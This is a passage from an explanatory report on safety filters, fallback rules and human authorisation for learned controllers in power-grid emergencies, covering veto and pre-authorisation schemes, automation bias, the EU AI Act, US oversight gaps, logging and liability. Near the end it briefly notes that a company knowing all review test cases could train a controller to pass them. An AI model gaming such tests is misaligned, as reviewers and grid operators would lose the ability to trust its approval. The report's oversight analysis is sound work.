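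On the benchmarks, 60 events pushed at least one relay to its setting, and the optimiser found a certified fix for 34 of them. All 34 prevented trips within the one-second window. In six cases on the British grid, however, the voltage kept rising and plants tripped afterwards. Planning for two seconds solved this but required 1.3 to 2 times as much reactive power.

Albustami and Taha designed the method to advise control rooms and did not test it on a learned controller's proposals. The following example shows how it could filter those proposals.

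### A proposal to shed 400 MW

Suppose frequency on the example grid is 49.2 Hz and the grid is short of 400 MW, so frequency is falling by 0.083 Hz a second. Voltage on the 400 kV network is high, at 420 kV. A 600 MW solar plant connects through a local 220 kV network, where the voltage is 240.6 kV. The plant's relay trips at 242 kV.

A learned controller proposes to shed 400 MW of load. This would end the shortage, but the customers it would disconnect are also absorbing 100 MVAr. If each 28 MVAr of lost absorption raises the grid voltage by 1 kV, as near Granada, disconnecting them will raise the voltage by 3.6 kV on the main grid and by about 2 kV on the local network.

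| Quantity checked | Predicted value | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Steady at 49.2 Hz | At least 49.0 Hz | Accept |
| Voltage on the main grid | 423.6 kV | At most 435 kV | Accept |
| Voltage at the plant's relay | 242.6 kV | Below 242 kV | Reject |

A filter that checked only frequency would let the plant trip, leaving the grid short of 600 MW instead of 400 MW. If the plant had been absorbing reactive power at a power factor of 0.98, its loss would raise the grid voltage by another 4.4 kV. Also checking the main grid's voltage would not prevent the trip, because that voltage stays well within Spain's limit.

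The proposal fails the relay check, but a small change would let it pass. If nearby inverters first absorb another 60 MVAr, shedding the load raises the voltage at the relay to only 241.4 kV. The inverters might need a tenth of a second, during which frequency falls by less than 0.01 Hz. The original proposal could also pass if the customers were far from the plant. If shedding them had a quarter of the effect on the plant's voltage, the relay would measure 241.1 kV.

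Simply blocking the action would be a poor choice. Frequency would reach 48.8 Hz in 4.8 seconds, and under the British settings, relays would then shed 5% of demand, or 1.2 GW. At the same power factor, this would remove 300 MVAr of absorption, three times as much as the blocked action would have removed. Large-scale shedding had a similar effect in the 2,000-bus simulation, where relays shed 6.6 GW in half a second and voltages at the plants reached 131% of normal.

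### What to do when the check fails

A filter needs a default action for when it can't give a reliable answer. Doing nothing is often suitable in normal operation, but during a cascade it can let the next plant disconnect.

Small errors in the grid model can invalidate safety certificates. In the example, the relay has a margin of 1.4 kV, so an error in its trip setting of 1% of nominal voltage, or 2.2 kV, would exceed the margin. On the three larger benchmarks, an uncertainty of this size removed all but one of the certificates. When Albustami and Taha calculated relay voltages from measurements taken elsewhere, a 0.6% error in the transformer ratio removed all of them.

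If the filter detects missing data, it should reject load shedding near the uncertain relay and fall back on battery discharge and reactive absorption together, within fixed output limits. This helps support frequency and tends to lower voltage even if the exact settings are unknown. The ordinary under-frequency relays should stay in service. An undetected error is more dangerous, so the filter should compare each prediction with what happens next. If the difference exceeds the allowed error, control should pass to the simple local rules.

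**The measurements are old.** The voltage near Granada rose by about 17 kV in a minute before the Spanish blackout, or roughly 0.28 kV a second. The relay margin in the example corresponds to 2.4 kV on the main grid. A measurement 4 seconds old could hide a rise of 1.1 kV, and after about 9 seconds the whole margin could be gone. The filter should therefore use

usable margin = measured margin − fastest expected rise × age of the measurement.

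When the usable margin reaches zero, the devices should return to their local voltage and frequency rules, gradually and not all at once. Repeating the last central command is reasonable for a second or two but could be harmful if a plant has tripped since. The Granada trip alone raised the nearby voltage by about 6 kV.

Screening 74 events on the 2,000-bus grid took 220 seconds. That is about 3 seconds per event, longer than the 0.05 to 1 second the relays in these tests took to trip. The barrier filter by Albustami and colleagues was much faster, averaging no more than 15.4 milliseconds in any test, but its slowest calculation took 86.9 milliseconds, more than four times the 20 milliseconds available.

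If a check does not finish in time, the action should never count as approved, and the system should default to a response that engineers or software screened before the event, as in a remedial action scheme. Albustami and Taha suggest preparing such responses after each update of the grid's measured state. A stored response is valid only while the grid resembles the one it was screened against, so local rules are safer after several unexpected trips.

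In some states, no safe action exists, so a filter that allows only safe actions would block every option. In one test on the 39-bus grid, disconnecting a load pushed a plant's voltage past its relay setting within 5 milliseconds. The fastest device that could lower the voltage needed 20 milliseconds to start, and 11 plants tripped.

The default should then be the action with the least expected harm, and doing nothing should be assessed like any other option. Engineers have to rank the harms beforehand. For example, they might accept a brief voltage violation to avoid a plant trip, and a planned block of load shedding to avoid a total collapse. The barrier filter by Albustami and colleagues similarly allows violations but penalises them. In a severe voltage test, the simulated grid collapsed after 2.6 seconds without the filter but survived the full 3.8 seconds with it, although voltages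 still went outside their limits.

If the screening finds such an event before it happens, operators still have minutes to reconnect a reactor, slow down a planned change in solar output or postpone switching a line.

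## Who authorises an action that no person can approve in time

A safety filter can block a learned controller's dangerous commands, but somebody still has to give the controller permission to act. An operator can approve each action if there are ten minutes to decide, but not if there is only one second. In that case, any human decision has to come earlier, so it has to cover a whole class of actions.

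### Four arrangements and the time each needs

In the slowest arrangement, software proposes each action and waits for an operator to approve it. With a veto, the software announces an action and carries it out after a set delay unless an operator stops it. An operator can also arm the system, switching it on beforehand and letting it act without further approval until someone switches it off. Under pre-authorisation, an organisation approves a class of automatic actions under stated conditions, often months ahead. The system may then act whenever those conditions hold, whoever is on shift.

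Suppose a measurement takes 4 seconds to reach a central computer, the computer chooses an action in 1 second, and the command takes 4 seconds to reach the devices and change their output. Requiring approval adds perhaps 30 seconds for an operator to notice the proposal, understand it and answer. Allowing a veto adds a waiting period of, say, 15 seconds. The table compares the totals with the time available in three emergencies.

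| Arrangement | Total time | Texas 2021 (9 minutes) | Spain 2025 (19 seconds) | Wyoming 2025 (0.6 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator approves each action | 39 s | In time | Too late | Too late |
| Operator can veto | 24 s | In time | Too late | Too late |
| Operator arms the system | 9 s | In time | In time | Too late unless the device acts on its own |
| Organisation pre-authorises | 9 s | In time | In time | Too late unless the device acts on its own |

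The nine minutes in Texas is the delay set on the generators' relay timers. The 19 seconds in Spain is the time between the Granada trip and the first trips in Badajoz. Describing an action there as "in time" assumes that the inverters' settings let them absorb more reactive power.

Cutting the veto period to 3 seconds would bring the total down to 12, but hardly anyone could read and judge a proposal in 3 seconds. A better variant is to act at once and let the operator reverse the action afterwards. That suits a battery, which can stop discharging almost immediately, but not an oil refinery, which can take weeks to restart.

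Grids already rely on authority given in advance. An under-frequency relay is authorised to disconnect its block of customers at any time. A remedial action scheme needs an approved design and must also be armed for the conditions of the day. Even operators who order load shedding by hand use authority their organisation gave them beforehand.

### When each arrangement works best

Approval is worth the delay when the operator has information that the software lacks, such as that a repair crew is working on a line or that a hospital's backup generator is out of service. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas system operator ERCOT, describes machine learning in a supporting role, in which software makes recommendations and operators decide. In Ohio in 2003, operators had an hour, so they had time to spend 39 seconds on a well-checked action.

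Approving every action is impractical when there are many small ones. An operator who had to approve 200 battery adjustments an hour would face one every 18 seconds and soon accept them without looking. With a veto, the same operator can ignore the routine adjustments and concentrate on the few that look odd.

Operators arm a scheme by switching it on in advance, so they have hours to think. If they see a storm coming, they can arm the scheme for the lines in its path and switch it off when the weather clears. But other people need to know whether the scheme is on, and in Wyoming some of them did not know.

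Pre-authorisation can involve the most deliberation of any arrangement, even though it may look like the one with the least human control. Engineers from several organisations can spend months on one decision, running simulations and arguing about the results without the pressure of an emergency. Neighbouring companies can also plan around a response they know in advance. But nobody reconsiders the decision when an event differs from those the engineers had in mind.

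### The case for caution and the case for autonomy

A 2024 NERC white paper on AI in real-time grid operations recommends that the operator have the final input on actions that AI generates. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, which NERC sent to the US Department of Energy in April 2024, gives automation a larger role. It suggests that AI, instead of people, could adjust protection settings as conditions change, and it lists instant decisions about load and voltage among the possible uses. NERC calls this a preliminary view, and it drew the list from public material that included a slide presentation and some AI-generated text, so the list is weak evidence of what AI can safely do.

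The two positions are compatible if a person reviews each new setting before a relay uses it. AI would propose the setting, and the relay would still act without waiting for approval.

The most detailed official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine cybersecurity and intelligence agencies in seven countries, including the US agency CISA, published on 3 December 2025. It covers the equipment that runs grids, plants and water systems. The agencies judge that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because such models may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. They advise owners to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, since problems can grow before operators notice them.

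The agencies also warn that tighter coupling of actions raises the risk of cascading failure. Coupling is tight when one part of a system reacts to another so quickly that there is little slack between them. If a grid has separate rules for its batteries, inverters and load shedding, the other two still work when one rule is wrong. But when a single learned controller directs all three, one error can affect all of them in the same second.

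This advice is voluntary and doesn't ban machine learning. CISA and its partners list small pre-trained models in local controllers among the established and potential uses of AI, where they can help balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. They also count ordinary automatic logic, including some plant safety systems, as AI that does not use machine learning, and nobody is proposing that an operator approve the actions of a relay.

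Advocates of autonomous energy systems base their case on the speed and number of the devices. Kroposki and others at the US laboratory that developed eGridGPT have argued for grids made of cells that control themselves, because operators cannot direct millions of batteries, cars and solar panels one by one. On this view, requiring approval for an action that must happen within a second amounts to forbidding it. A fixed rule then acts instead, and it may disconnect more customers than necessary.

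Both sides accept automatic action and agree that people should make the important decisions beforehand. They disagree about whether engineers can test a learned rule and predict its behaviour well enough to approve it in advance, as they approve fixed rules.

### Can a learned rule earn the same permission?

Engineers tested the upgraded Jim Bridger scheme with 130 cases, which was reasonable because they knew the formula. If the scheme sheds the right amount at flows of 2,000 and 2,400 MW with the same table entry, it will also shed the right amount at 2,200 MW. A neural network that is correct at two tested points may still be wrong between them, so 130 correct results would be much weaker evidence that it will handle the next case correctly.

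Defenders of learned rules can answer that a predictable fixed rule may still be a bad one, as when relays in Wyoming disconnected healthy lines exactly as designed. A small neural network that is no longer being trained also responds to the same measurements with the same action. A language model may not, because its developers usually build some randomness into its answers.

A rough calculation shows how good a learned rule would have to be. Suppose an emergency occurs once a year on a grid that serves 24 GW. A fixed rule deals with it by disconnecting 1,000 MW for an hour, so customers lose 1,000 MWh. A learned controller usually disconnects only 400 MW for an hour, but with probability p it causes a total blackout lasting ten hours, which costs 240,000 MWh. It loses less energy on average only if

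400 × (1 − p) + 240,000 × p < 1,000,

so p must be below about 0.25%, or one failure in 400 emergencies. If the fixed rule itself causes a blackout in 0.25% of emergencies, the learned controller can fail twice as often and still break even. People may also care more about avoiding a rare national blackout than this average suggests, which would make the requirement stricter.

To be 95% confident of a failure rate below 0.25%, engineers would need about 1,200 independent tests without a failure. With one real emergency a year, nearly all of these tests would have to run in simulators. The learned storage controllers by Al-Refai and colleagues have passed only 24 simulated trials.

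On present evidence, the cautious side is right about learned controllers with wide powers, but the case for autonomy is much stronger when the controller operates within fixed limits. If every command possible within those limits is tolerable, an organisation can approve the limits without predicting which command the controller will issue. Much of the benefit may remain, because the controller can still select which batteries to use and how to divide the work.

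### How well people supervise automation

A veto or an off switch helps only if the person using it notices the problem. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which 80 students carried out a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was highly reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid facing the same events. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments contradicted it.

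These were students with little at stake, and a trained operator might do better. But even a good supervisor has a hard job when errors are rare. Suppose a controller makes 1,000 proposals and one is dangerous. If the operator catches dangerous proposals 35% of the time and mistakenly stops 2% of the good ones, the veto prevents 0.35 dangerous actions on average and blocks about 20 useful ones. The veto is worthwhile only if a dangerous action does at least about 57 times as much harm as blocking a useful one. That could be true of a command that might start a cascade, but probably not of routine charging.

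People can also lose skills they no longer practise. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying remained mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. A grid operator's work consists mostly of mental tasks like these.

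The clearest recent numbers come from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after doctors there began using AI to spot growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The study was observational, so differences between the two groups of patients may explain part of the drop.

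Late takeover matters most in emergencies, and most research on it concerns cars. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no immediate danger. Drivers with nothing else to do took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Drivers may also steer poorly at first after they take over. In another simulator study, *Transition to manual* by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

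A grid operator has to work out the state of hundreds of lines from screens and alarms, so they can't take over in time if a controller fails with ten seconds left. The grid's devices have to follow simple automatic rules until the grid is stable, and then the operator can take over. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors and to keep up their manual skills. For grid operators, this would mean regular simulator sessions with the controller off, and some with it running but giving wrong output.

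### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the management and operation of electricity, gas, water or heating supply. A learned controller that sheds load to prevent a grid collapse would probably count as a safety component, but one that charges batteries when power is cheap probably would not, even though its mistakes could overload a street transformer.

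It isn't settled which controllers count as high-risk safety components under the Act. Its preamble describes these components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. This description fits an emergency controller better than one that runs the grid all day, even if both can send the same dangerous command. According to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

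The Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. These measures should be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

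The Act does not require a person to approve each action. An armed or pre-authorised controller could comply if operators can switch it off and the devices then return to safe local rules. But pressing a stop button after five seconds can't undo what the controller has already done. For fast actions, the oversight duty has to be met mainly through the controller's limits and tests done beforehand.

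Providers of such systems for critical infrastructure can generally assess their own compliance, without an outside body. They must repeat the assessment after a substantial change, unless the system continues to learn and they specified the change in the original assessment. This could allow a company to retrain a controller within bounds set in advance. But the company would judge those bounds itself, which is a much weaker check than the independent review that NERC requires for remedial schemes.

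None of these duties applies yet, because an amending regulation postponed them from August 2026. The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that stand-alone high-risk systems, which include safety components of the electricity supply, now have until 2 December 2027. AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules has until 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that the amendment clarifies a grace period for systems already on the market. These are generally exempt from the new duties until someone significantly changes their design, so a controller that a utility installs in 2027 could stay outside the rules for years.

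### Gaps in American oversight

NERC oversees more than 1,800 registered organisations in North America under more than 100 binding reliability standards. The law that gives it this power covers the transmission network and the generation needed to keep that network reliable, but excludes facilities used in local distribution.

A company that directs 100,000 home batteries of 5 kW each controls 500 MW, about as much as one of Jim Bridger's coal units. The owner of the coal unit must follow NERC's standards. The battery company may not have to, because its devices are on local networks and NERC's authority excludes local facilities. NERC's authority over the company is unclear at best, although the company arguably uses the transmission network when it sells services there. FERC's new data standards will give planners more information about the batteries but won't govern how the company chooses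 its commands. State regulators or the company's market contracts could govern those choices.

Some states are only beginning to find out what AI their utilities use. New York's Public Service Commission launched an audit of gas, water and electric utilities on 17 September 2026 (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). According to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*, utilities must file a complete inventory of their AI uses and disclose their policies, which the commission will compare with common governance frameworks. The commission fears invented output, configuration errors, attacks and systems that break down in unfamiliar conditions, and it admits that the extent of AI use in the state's utilities "remains unclear".

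According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), utilities will report twice a year and state whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI. The first filings were due within 60 days, by mid-November. Regulators and utilities have so far described uses such as inspecting equipment, predicting outages and answering customers, but not emergency control. Regulators could learn from the reports when that changes, provided the reports also cover software that other companies run for a utility.

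Arizona's approach is more exploratory. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026) announces a proceeding, opened in March, on using AI in the daily operation of plants and distribution systems. Its stated purpose is to deliver energy and water more efficiently and reliably.

### Reconstructing what the system read and did

After a blackout, investigators need to know what each controller measured, what it did and why. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026), one expert says that most utilities could not reconstruct this for an AI system. That is a single opinion, but the causes are well understood. *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026) explains that an AI system's behaviour depends on models that can give different answers to the same input, and on data, configurations and policies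 that change over time. A copy of the model is therefore not enough to reconstruct what the system did.

Establishing what the controller read and did mostly requires good records. Suppose it receives 1,000 measurements of 4 bytes each, ten times a second. A complete log of these measurements grows by about 3.5 GB a day, or roughly 630 GB in six months, which fits on one ordinary disk. The log must also include the version of the model, every setting, the filter's decision, the command sent and the device's response. Clocks on different devices must agree to within a few milliseconds so that investigators can establish the order of events in a fast collapse.

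CISA and its partners add that an AI system should have its own identity in the logs, separate from those of people and ordinary machine accounts. Otherwise, investigators may not be able to tell whether an operator or the AI opened a circuit breaker.

Explaining why a controller acted is harder. With a fixed neural network, engineers can replay the logged measurements and get the same action, then change one measurement at a time to find out which mattered. If lowering one substation's voltage reading by 2 kV would have prevented the load shedding, that reading was probably decisive. A language model may answer differently when replayed, and the explanation it wrote at the time may not describe how it made its choice. The agencies consider it an open question whether current explanation tools are good enough for industrial control.

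Companies also have to keep logs long enough for investigators to use them. The AI Act will require at least six months, but the expert panel on the Iberian blackout took almost 11 months to publish its final report, and Spain's regulator expected to close about 50 cases only after 23 months. Companies should therefore preserve the relevant logs as soon as an event occurs, without waiting for a request.

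### Who answers for the result

CISA and its partners hold that humans are ultimately responsible for safety, and they advise companies to define everyone's role before an incident. That doesn't settle which humans are responsible. Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, has said it wants to automate routine work but not accountability, according to Utility Dive. It declined to say which processes it would hand to AI agents, so outsiders can't judge how it will separate routine work from accountability.

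Pre-authorisation offers a workable way to divide responsibility. If a controller stays within its approved limits and still causes harm, the organisation that approved the limits should be responsible. If the controller breaks a limit, or runs a version that nobody tested, the company that operates it should be responsible. The developer is responsible for faults it knew about and did not disclose. The operator on shift should not be blamed for failing to stop an action within a second, but can fairly be blamed for arming a system in conditions that the approval excluded.

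This division is a proposal, and courts may disagree with it. In the EU, a new product liability directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product. It also lets a court presume a defect when a company fails to hand over relevant evidence, which is a strong reason to keep good logs. The directive covers injury and damage to private property, but not the lost production that usually makes up much of a blackout's cost.

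### What a pre-authorisation should specify

Agreements on flexible data centres already contain some of the necessary terms. Emerald AI, whose software passes utilities' requests to data centres, told Utility Dive that both sides agree on the terms beforehand. The utility sets the maximum size, frequency and duration of reductions in power use, and the minimum notice. The data centre sets minimum power levels that protect its critical work. This is the vendor's own description. The utility still requests each reduction under these agreements, whereas a fast emergency controller starts by itself and would therefore need stricter terms.

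The table gives possible terms for a company that controls 200 MW of home batteries on a 50 Hz grid. The numbers are illustrative.

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Frequency is below 49.7 Hz, measurements are less than 2 seconds old, and the grid is in a state that the tests covered |
| Permitted actions | Stop charging, discharge, and absorb reactive power where local voltage is high. The controller may not disconnect customers or change protection settings |
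| Limits | At most 200 MW and 60 MVAr for 15 minutes, no battery below 20% charge, and no local limit broken |
| Logs | All measurements, versions, settings, blocked proposals, commands and device responses, kept until any investigation ends |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or at once if the company retrains the controller outside agreed bounds or the grid changes substantially |
| Fallback | Each device returns to its own voltage and frequency rules, at staggered times |

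The list of permitted actions matters as much as the limits. On the earlier example grid, discharging 200 MW more than needed from the batteries would raise an already low frequency by only about 0.04 Hz a second. If the controller could also start charging the batteries, a wrong command could deepen the shortage.

Several organisations have to agree to the terms. The system operator can judge the effect on the whole grid, but only the distribution company knows what each street can carry. The system operator should cap the total for all companies, since the same fault in five 200 MW fleets would affect 1,000 MW. Until the controller has a record of good performance, the operator should hold enough other reserves to manage without it.

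An approval should be limited at first. The company could first run the controller without letting it send commands, and compare its choices with what operators and existing schemes did. The company could then let it control 10 MW, and the full 200 MW after independent reviewers had examined its behaviour in real disturbances. Large disturbances are rare, so this stage would mainly reveal practical faults such as late messages and wrong settings, and severe events would still have to be tested in simulators.

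Expiry is the approval term that suits learned controllers least, because companies may retrain them faster than anyone can review them. The approval could instead specify fixed tests and a permitted range of changes, so that a new version needs no full review if it passes the tests and stays within the range. Reviewers should keep some test cases secret, because a company that knows them all could train its controller to pass them.

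Operators need to be able to suspend the approval at any time. Suspension should set off an alarm in every control room that relies on the controller, and any study of the grid should then assume that the controller is off. The devices should also fall back automatically when a condition no longer holds or a log stops recording, since an operator may not notice either in time.
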